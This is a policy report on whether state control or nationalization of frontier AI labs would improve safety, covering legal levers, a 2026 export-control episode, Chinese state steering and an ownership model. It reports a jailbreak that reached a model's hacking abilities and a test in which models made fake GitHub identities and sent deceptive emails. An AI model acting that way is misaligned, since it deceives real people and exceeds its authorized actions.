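# Would a Government Takeover of Frontier AI Labs Make Development Safer?

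## What a government takeover would mean, and what counts as safer

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Shareholders own these companies, and their executives decide what to build and when to sell it. During 2025 and 2026 people began to question that arrangement, mainly because the models had become useful for breaking into computer networks and for military and intelligence work. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the US government own half of the big AI companies, and in the same week President Trump said he was talking with the companies about making the public "a partner". *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) covers both ideas and the objections of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

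Nationalization ordinarily means that the state takes ownership of a company or its essential assets. People in this debate use the word far more loosely, for anything from a government shareholding to a single secret laboratory modeled on the Manhattan Project. In this report, a government takeover means any arrangement in which the state has final authority over what a lab trains and releases, whoever owns it.

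### What a lab decides

To train a model, a lab collects an enormous amount of text and other data, fills a data center with specialized chips, and runs software that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the data well. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests. Someone has to decide when to start a training run, how large to make it, and how much staff time and computing power to spend on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

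Staff then test whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and whether it deceives people or goes beyond its task. A bad result matters only if somebody has the authority to stop work because of it, and in a private lab that person works for the company.

Engineers use a new model on the lab's own code and research before any customer sees it, and this internal use gets less public attention than release. During this period, the model could escape its operators' control or a spy could steal its weights, so a government that controls only release does little to prevent either.

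Releasing a model involves several choices. According to The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and made a separate version called Fable for the public. A lab can also publish a model's weights, which is irreversible, and it decides which customers and uses to refuse.

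### Who owns, who decides, and how many labs there are

The word "nationalization" combines three things that can vary separately: who owns a lab, who makes the decisions just described, and how many labs there are. In the United States at the end of 2026, private owners own several rival labs and mostly make their own decisions.

A government can make decisions for AI labs without owning them. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without taking a stake in the company. Anthropic had already judged the model ready, but officials believed they knew of a way around its safeguards. In China this arrangement is normal. The leading labs are private or nearly so, while the authorities register models, allocate computing power, steer state purchasing and issue informal guidance. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and doubts that Beijing would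 gain from seizing the labs, since a seized lab might lose its best researchers.

The state can also own part of a company without controlling its decisions. Ma describes talks about AI firms voluntarily giving shares to the government, which would pass the returns to the public, perhaps as dividends to households. The government could hold these shares and leave every decision about training and release to the companies, but it might not. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler examined the stakes that the Trump administration took in 2025, including 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share", which carries special rights, in U.S. Steel. He found that the government used small holdings to exert a great deal of leverage over company decisions. For example, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the administration used its golden share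 to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

A government could own several frontier AI labs that compete with each other. No country has done this yet, but the United States did something similar with nuclear weapons. The federal government owned both Los Alamos and Livermore, and the University of California managed both, but the two labs competed for decades to design warheads.

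A government could also create a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government might monopolize the computing power that large training runs need. The companies would keep their shareholders but lose the ability to compete, which comes close to nationalization in practice. Several parties could run a single project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments led by the United States, with frontier training at one site and shared decisions.

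An argument that has circulated since 2024 holds that control matters more than ownership. A government worried about national security wants particular things, such as assured military access, protection of the weights from foreign spies, and a say over who the customers are. It can get each through a separate measure, for example by stationing inspectors inside the lab or licensing large training runs, without buying trillion-dollar companies whose AI work is tied into the rest of their business. On this view, full nationalization is a last resort, and the line between regulating a lab and nationalizing it gets blurry. Skeptics reply that this treats AI as a normal industry, and that a government truly frightened of superintelligent systems would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles. The two sides disagree much more about how alarmed governments will become than about what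 governments would want to control.

### The ladder of control

The levers fall into a rough order, from knowing what a lab does to running it.

1. Reporting. The lab tells the state what it is training and what its tests found. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this of developers of powerful models, and of operators of large computing clusters, until the Trump administration revoked it.
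2. Testing before release. State experts examine the model themselves. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary version, under which labs can give the government 30 days of early access for classified tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed the accompanying test framework in August.
3. Permission to release. The lab may not launch until the state agrees. Trump's order stopped short of this, and yet officials did much the same thing in the Fable 5 case, with no settled procedure for resolving the disagreement.
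4. Direction of work. The state decides what the lab builds, for whom, and which uses it may refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about this last power. The company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.
5. Ownership. The state holds some or all of the company. Sanders's bill would give it half, together with the power to block decisions that could harm the public.
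6. Consolidation. Several labs become one project, with or without state ownership.

In what is usually called soft nationalization, a company stays private while the state decides some of what it may build, release or refuse. This begins when the company needs the state's permission to release a model. A full takeover requires the state to direct training as well. Ownership ranks high among forms of state control because it is hard to reverse and usually brings the other powers with it, but a government that only collected dividends would have less control over safety than one that only issued licenses.

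A government does not have to take these steps in order. The Cairo Review expects the United States to move gradually, from visibility to conditional permission to classified work inside the labs, and to consider seizure only if those measures fail or a crisis hits. The possible triggers it lists include a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold in hacking or biology, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

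### Three kinds of danger

"Safer" needs taking apart as well, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another.

Some harm comes from the model itself doing something that neither its developers nor its users wanted. In the worst case, they cannot stop or correct it, which people in the field call loss of control. This risk depends partly on how careful the lab is, including how long it tests, whether staff report bad news, and whether anyone cuts corners for fear that a rival will get there first.

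Outsiders can also cause harm. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, or a terrorist group might use a released model to design a weapon. Guards, secrecy and limits on access help prevent this.

Another risk is that whoever legitimately controls the system misuses it. A company could use it to manipulate the public or corner an economy, and a government could use it to spy on its citizens and stay in power. Security against intruders doesn't prevent this, because the people misusing the system already have access to it. Dividing power and letting outsiders see how the system is used help.

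Putting a lab under military security would make theft harder, but it would also shut out independent researchers who might have found flaws in the model and give the officials in charge more power over everyone else. Whether this makes development safer depends on how much one fears each of these dangers.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated several possible futures by risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development. One future is a world like today's, with private labs and light regulation. Another is a US national project, in which the government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide.

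| Risk | Private labs, light regulation | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Medium | High |
| Lasting bad outcome, such as a stable authoritarian regime | Medium | High |

These are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and they concern a project that races. A cautious state project might rate better on loss of control. In their view, centralizing helps against misuse because there are fewer copies of the dangerous models and one place to apply safeguards. It makes abuse by whoever holds the models worse, and it doesn't help with loss of control, since they think nobody yet knows how to control such systems. War doesn't fit neatly under any of the three dangers. The risk of war comes from racing between states, which can also increase all three.

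### Safer than what?

This report judges the safety of a takeover against competing private labs under the laws and voluntary arrangements in force at the end of 2026. A different baseline could easily give a different answer. If competition leads private labs to skip tests, a state project that runs them is a gain. If the law already made every lab run the same tests under outside auditors, the same project might change little except to remove the auditors. The comparison is also skewed if it sets a real company, with its documented failures, against an imaginary government that is competent and patient, or a real government against an idealized company, as defenders of the labs do.

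Current oversight, the real baseline for comparison, has obvious gaps. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a frontier reasoning model that was on sale for a month in 2025 before its developer published any assessment of how people might misuse it. The federal government's testing framework is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the text. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued against accepting these systems' outputs based on faith in institutions rather than evidence that others can verify.

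But the baseline already includes a good deal of government involvement. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, new models before release. It later dropped the request. While the request stood, government influence meant less outside testing. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November that staff at the US testing center, part of the Commerce Department, now report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the center's independence. So the choice is between more and less control by a particular state with its own habits. Someone who thinks these arrangements will soon improve should set a higher bar for a takeover than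 someone who expects them to collapse.

### Who argues what

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to seize the labs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on October 30, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says its owners cannot be trusted with it. He cites an Anthropic-backed draft bill that would let regulators block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and he reads the threshold as permission for anything smaller. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and another who resigned, saying the labs were "gambling with our lives".

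Some readers took this for a call to bail the companies out. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, answered three days later that the owners should get nothing. He calls it "a sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president give defense needs priority in private production, as the legal tool. He had raised the idea a year earlier in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, arguing that companies that describe their work as vital to national security have supplied the reason for taking it from them. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, reach a similar conclusion through a financial argument.

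In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer argues against both outright government ownership and softer versions such as equity stakes. He says little about accidents. His concern is that when political decisions replace competition, firms court officials instead of customers, new companies cannot enter the market, and the government gains the means to shape what AI systems tell people. His precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, who was put in charge of the board, found it so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it. For the risks that AI does pose, Thierer would rely on broad taxes and on rules that apply to everyone.

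Sacks, writing on June 5, shares Ackerman's fear of a few people holding an instrument of enormous power, but he has the state in mind. Ma quotes his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sacks said a "central government AI" could watch Americans on a mass scale, rewrite history and make public benefits depend on approved behavior. He thought the AI companies had brought Sanders's bill on themselves by advertising the dangers of their technology without explaining its benefits, and he joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax".

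## How a government gains control of a lab

American law has no procedure for taking control of an AI lab, and no federal statute requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. The government does have powers that Congress wrote to deal with other things, such as steel, spare parts, encryption software and sabotaged equipment. Officials began applying these powers to AI in 2023 and have extended them much further since early 2026. The original purpose of each power matters for safety, because a law meant to keep goods away from foreigners restricts a model quite differently from a law meant to keep factories producing.

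### Priority orders

Under the Defense Production Act (DPA), an agency can attach a priority rating to a defense contract, and the company must accept the order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which in the AI industry would mean chips and data centers. In 2020 President Trump used the act to press General Motors into making ventilators. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers also relied on the act.

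A lab could resist a priority order by arguing that it does not sell what the government ordered, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's Claude models without the company's limits on their use, Anthropic could reply that no such product exists, and the government could answer that it wanted the same models under a different contract. This argument was nearly tested in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use, but he then chose another way to pressure the company. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, Associated Press, 2026) covers the Defense Production Act's role.

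Priority orders under the Defense Production Act can make a company produce something sooner, but they are a poor way to make one stop a training run, which limits their use for safety. The act's allocation power could do more. A president who directed scarce chips to one lab and away from its rivals would go a long way toward creating a single national project, without buying a stake in any lab.

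### The "supply chain risk" label

Hegseth chose to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label comes from procurement law, which lets officials keep a supplier out of government systems if an adversary might use the supplier's products for sabotage. It does not order the company to do anything, but it costs the company business. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the effect as essentially a bar on federal contracts.

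A lab's remedy is to sue, as Anthropic did. In September the case was still in federal court, and many federal agencies were still using Claude. A presidential memorandum in early June had given officials a broader version of the same power, allowing them to end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. A lab that holds out can also expect competitors to replace it. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

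All this pressure depends on how much a lab wants the government as a customer, but export controls work even on a lab that sells the government nothing.

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export license. Its rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." The bureau can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately.

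A company that disobeys an export restriction risks criminal prosecution, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Federal law also exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. A company might have a good argument that a foreigner who chats with a model doesn't receive an export, since the weights stay on the company's servers. But its executives would risk prosecution while it made that argument, so in practice the company complies first and negotiates afterwards.

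### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5, a powerful cybersecurity system, and Fable 5, the public model built on it, with safeguards meant to keep ordinary users away from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the trouble started when researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos's abilities through Fable.

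SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) describes the days before the order. On June 9, Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had gotten malicious answers out of Fable within a few hours. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes produced several steps of malicious action. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about his researchers' findings. David Sacks said the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined.

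The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in his country had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners.

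Two weeks of negotiation followed. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let a small group of vetted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress". On June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed Anthropic's license requirement, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

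The release had conditions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

### The government as a judge of safety

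The episode is the best evidence so far of how the US government judges a frontier model under pressure. The government's case was thin, as far as Anthropic could see. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic checked the results and concluded that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

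Anthropic had strong reasons to play the problem down, since it had just filed for a stock market listing. Davies's findings sound worse than the company's description, and they came from a state institute with no commercial interest in the matter. The officials may have been right to worry, but outsiders cannot tell because the full details remain classified or in dispute.

The government imposed the controls two hours after Anthropic's refusal, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. No licensing agency with a statutory procedure would have matched that speed, which would have been about right if the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared. The government's record before then looks less impressive. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the British institute and private testers, for thousands of hours in all,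 but that work did not stop the launch. Officials acted only after hearing from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and also sells its own.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. On paper, an American criminal could keep using a jailbroken Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not even test a repair. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, including people defending networks, only because it could not sort its users by nationality. A deadline for a repair, or a pause on security-related requests alone, would have addressed the danger more directly. A month later, Rasser (2026) argued for such intermediate options in general in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. One lesson for developers came from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, whose *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised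 companies to consider internal controls for establishing their users' nationality.

It is harder to tell whether the models came back safer. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, which would be a real gain. But Lutnick's published conditions are promises about conduct, and none sets a level of jailbreak resistance that Fable had to reach. Anthropic had said all along that it did not think any company could reach perfect resistance. The most useful result of the affair may be Anthropic's own plan, announced in its *Newsroom*, to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on an industry-wide scale of jailbreak severity. Such a scale would at least have given the two sides a common measure to argue about in June.

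The controls also limited only who could use the models, which addressed misuse by outsiders but not what the models might do on their own. In July, after the models had returned, the British institute ran cybersecurity tests in which Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately switched off key safeguards and given the models internet access, so the tests did not reflect ordinary use.

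### Testing before release

On June 2, ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed an executive order on the same problem. His officials had planned a version with a 90-day review, which he was due to sign on May 21. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called to argue that a 90-day wait would slow American labs against China. The version he signed cut the period to 30 days.

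Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code security, runs classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which it helps officials choose. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license, so a lab can decline to take part without penalty under the order.

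The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at designing pathogens or deceiving its own developers. The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Representative Don Beyer, who complained of the "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed".

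The August framework that put the order into practice narrowed it further. The White House kept the text private, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described it using accounts from people who knew of it. It covers only closed models, which appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible, so they would miss a danger that arises early in training. The company's own staff would have limited access to a model during the review, which partly addresses the gap around internal use but also keeps staff who cannot use the model from studying it for faults.

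Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and in May Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed to the same (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). By October officials had used voluntary reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

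How voluntary this cooperation is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. In late June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that officials expected early access and constant consultation before any major launch.

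### The threat behind the requests

In an October interview covered in Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026), Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited old limits on exporting encryption as precedent and said the executive branch had many other tools, including prosecution by the Justice Department. He pointed to Anthropic's two hours in June as proof that the government would act.

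Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump created in the autumn under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It works from an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". When it adopted its charter in mid-October, it discussed no new laws or rules and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Michael's part is a system through which labs would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body.

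Curi places Michael and Sacks among the officials who are wary of regulation because it might slow the labs down. That position is fairly consistent with the threat, because a threat, unlike a rule, does not bind the officials who make it. A lab therefore cannot know in advance what will count as refusing to cooperate.

By early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026). Audits might do more for safety than anything the Commerce Department did in June, but like the department's actions, they depend on a request from people who have shown that they can switch off a product.

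### Shares in the companies

The state can also become a shareholder, and so far the main proposals have come from Bernie Sanders and from the industry. Sanders's bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, paid in stock. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but not Google DeepMind, as part of a much larger company, so one of the leading labs would stay wholly private.

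Altman was floating a 5 percent stake for US sovereign funds in each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares, according to a June report.

A company can refuse to sell shares, whereas Sanders's tax would need an act of Congress and would certainly end up in court. As a middle way, the government can get a stake when a company needs something from it. It turned grants that Congress had approved for chip factories into Intel stock, and it required a golden share in U.S. Steel before approving the company's sale to a Japanese buyer. Frontier labs also need many things the government can influence, including chips, electricity, building permits and permission to sell abroad.

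With fifty percent of a lab's votes, the government could decide when a model is ready, and Sanders wants it to use them that way. Five percent would not be enough. Either stake could reduce trust in the labs abroad. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the government, and compared this to Washington's distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei. If foreign customers moved to models that no US official can test or recall, the US would control a smaller share of the world's AI.

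### Seizure and its price

The president cannot seize a lab on presidential authority alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that only Congress could authorize such a seizure. Congress had not authorized this one, and five years earlier it had considered and rejected a similar power. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

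The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not let the government take ownership of a company, although Ackerman names it as the tool for confiscation. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The remaining provisions let the president give certain orders priority and direct resources.

Congress could pass a law to take the labs, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market value. Anthropic alone was hoping for a valuation of $1 trillion at its stock market listing. Taking only the weights would still require compensation, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment. Ackerman's demand that the owners get nothing would need a constitutional amendment or a very different Court. A market crash would lower the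 price, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the state to step in when one happens.

Courts seldom treat a temporary ban on sales as a taking that requires compensation, so a government has a strong financial reason to control labs through orders rather than by buying them. It could stop Anthropic from selling its best models for 18 days with a letter that cost almost nothing, while buying the company would have cost more than the annual defense budget.

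### What Congress might add

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that mentions nationalization, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a model without taking part would cost a developer at least $1 million a day.

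The program would develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if it seems likely to arise. The bill would not authorize nationalization itself. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill defines "deploy" to cover only access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a dangerous model internally without breaking the deployment ban. The senators' bill went to committee. The Cairo Review found the same nationalization phrase in a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn and read it as a sign of contingency planning.

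Three newer bills had been proposed by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and Hashim and colleagues describe no ownership provisions in any of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which they see as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

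The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Beyer and two colleagues, goes furthest. Government testers would work inside the companies and examine models before internal use and before release. Regulators could limit how fast a lab's models grow in capability and require a set level of human oversight, which would allow them to forbid fully automated AI research. By this report's definition, a state with those powers over training and release would have taken over the labs, even though their shareholders would still own them. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the bills have better prospects than their predecessors, but they would still need the signature of a president whose task force prefers to work without legislation.

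### Steering in China

China's government can compel its labs more easily than Washington can, and it has less need to own them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The technical standard for the filing uses banks of test questions, and a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should refuse. Much of this testing concerns political content, so a government can strictly control the release of models and still learn very little about the risk of losing control of them.

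Chinese authorities can intervene through cybersecurity reviews and data rules, as well as through computing power and state purchasing. The Communist Party has cells inside many private firms, and state investors have taken 1 percent stakes, with a board seat, in subsidiaries of internet companies such as ByteDance. The right official can achieve with a phone call what the U.S. Commerce Department needed a formal directive to do.

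The Cairo Review has doubts about seizing China's leading labs because they depend on sought-after engineers, open exchange with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and freedom to try unusual ideas. Beijing can force cooperation, but a lab that answered to a ministry could fall behind even with first claim on the state's chips. Official policy reflects this worry. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms the place of private firms, and planning documents emphasize pay, attracting talent and letting people move between companies and research institutes.

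No government has seized a frontier lab, so any account of a takeover is a forecast, but milder government pressure has already slowed one lab's work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, one of the country's best labs, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and the model was late.

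## Whether public owners take more care than private ones

Pressure from Beijing slowed DeepSeek down, but a slower lab isn't necessarily more careful. People who favor a takeover think that a lab that no longer had to earn a profit would also test its models for longer, hold back the doubtful ones and devote more of its computing power to alignment.

A private AI company pays the full cost of testing in staff, chips and weeks of lost sales. If it skips a test and the model later helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the damage falls on the hospital and its patients. Courts can make the company pay, but only up to what it owns, so in a large enough disaster the victims would recover only a small part of their losses. Customers can't punish the company for skipping the test, because they never see that it did.

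Accidents do cost owners money, though. In June, Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model because of one jailbreak. The argument also depends on officials making better choices than private owners would in the same position. Economists worked on this problem in the 1990s, when American states were handing prisons to private companies and critics worried about what the companies would cut.

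### A model of cutting corners

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to run it. If a contract could cover everything that matters, ownership would make no difference, because the government could write the same terms for a company as for its own employees. Real contracts have gaps, and in the model, ownership means only the right to decide what the contract leaves out. The model fits a private lab under safety laws about as well as it fits a prison contractor, since Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another contract with gaps.

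A single manager runs the facility and can put effort into two things. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but also lowers quality by b(e), in a way that breaks no contract and that nobody could prove in court. Effort i improves quality, for a gain of β(i) after costs. In a lab, e might be the work of finding a way to cut pre-release testing from six weeks to two, and b(e) would be the extra risk. Alignment research would count as i. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit, and the returns to effort diminish.

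The manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it cost. A prime mark, as in c'(e), stands for the gain from that last unit. The conditions differ by owner:

- Best for society: c'(e) − b'(e) = 1 and β'(i) = 1
- Private owner: c'(e) = 1 and β'(i)/2 = 1
- Public owner: (λ/2)(c'(e) − b'(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β'(i) = 1

The private manager owns the facility, so she can cut costs without asking anyone. She keeps everything she saves and ignores the resulting loss of quality, b(e), which the public bears. She earns nothing from better quality unless the government agrees to pay extra for it, and the model assumes the two sides split that gain equally. She therefore cuts costs too much and invests too little in quality.

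The public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. The official who gives it cares about quality, so their bargain takes b(e) into account. But the manager's reward is smaller, because the state can replace her and still carry out some of her ideas. She can bargain only over λ, the share of the gains the state cannot get without her, and she receives half of it.

In this model, a public manager puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality. She works less on quality than a private manager would, unless she is irreplaceable, in which case she works equally hard on it. That should worry advocates of a takeover, because alignment research is a quality improvement. By this logic, a state lab would skip fewer tests but also invent fewer new ones. Hart and colleagues conclude that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

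### The example in numbers

For illustration only, suppose that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5, and that the hidden loss is a fixed fraction θ of the savings, so b(e) = θc(e).

The private owner sets 2/√e equal to 1, which gives e = 4 and savings of 8. For quality she sets 1/√i equal to 1, which gives i = 1 and a gain of 4. Subtracting her total effort of 5 and the hidden loss of 8θ leaves society with 7 − 8θ.

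The public manager's first condition gives √e = (1 − θ)/2, so she cuts costs less as the hidden loss θ grows. Her second condition gives i = 0.25, which produces a quality gain of 2. The net benefit to society is 1.75 + 1.75(1 − θ)².

| Hidden loss per unit saved (θ) | Private owner | Public owner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.63 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

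When cost cutting does little hidden damage, the private owner produces nearly twice as much value as the public one. When cost cutting destroys almost as much as it saves, society would be better off if the private manager had made no effort at all. The ranking of private and public ownership switches near θ = 0.63.

That switching point depends heavily on the assumptions. A private owner's effort on quality depends on somebody paying for it. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes in their work, but they have little reason to pay for protection that benefits only strangers. If a lab earns nothing from such an improvement, it won't make it. The private total then drops to 4 − 8θ, and the public owner is ahead once θ passes about 0.11. A government could change this without owning the lab, by paying for the improvement.

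With λ = 1, meaning the state could do nothing with a manager's ideas once she left, the public total becomes 3 + 3(1 − θ)² and the switch comes at θ = 0.33. So public ownership does better in the model when good researchers are hard to replace, provided that they stay. The model does not include rival employers who could hire them away.

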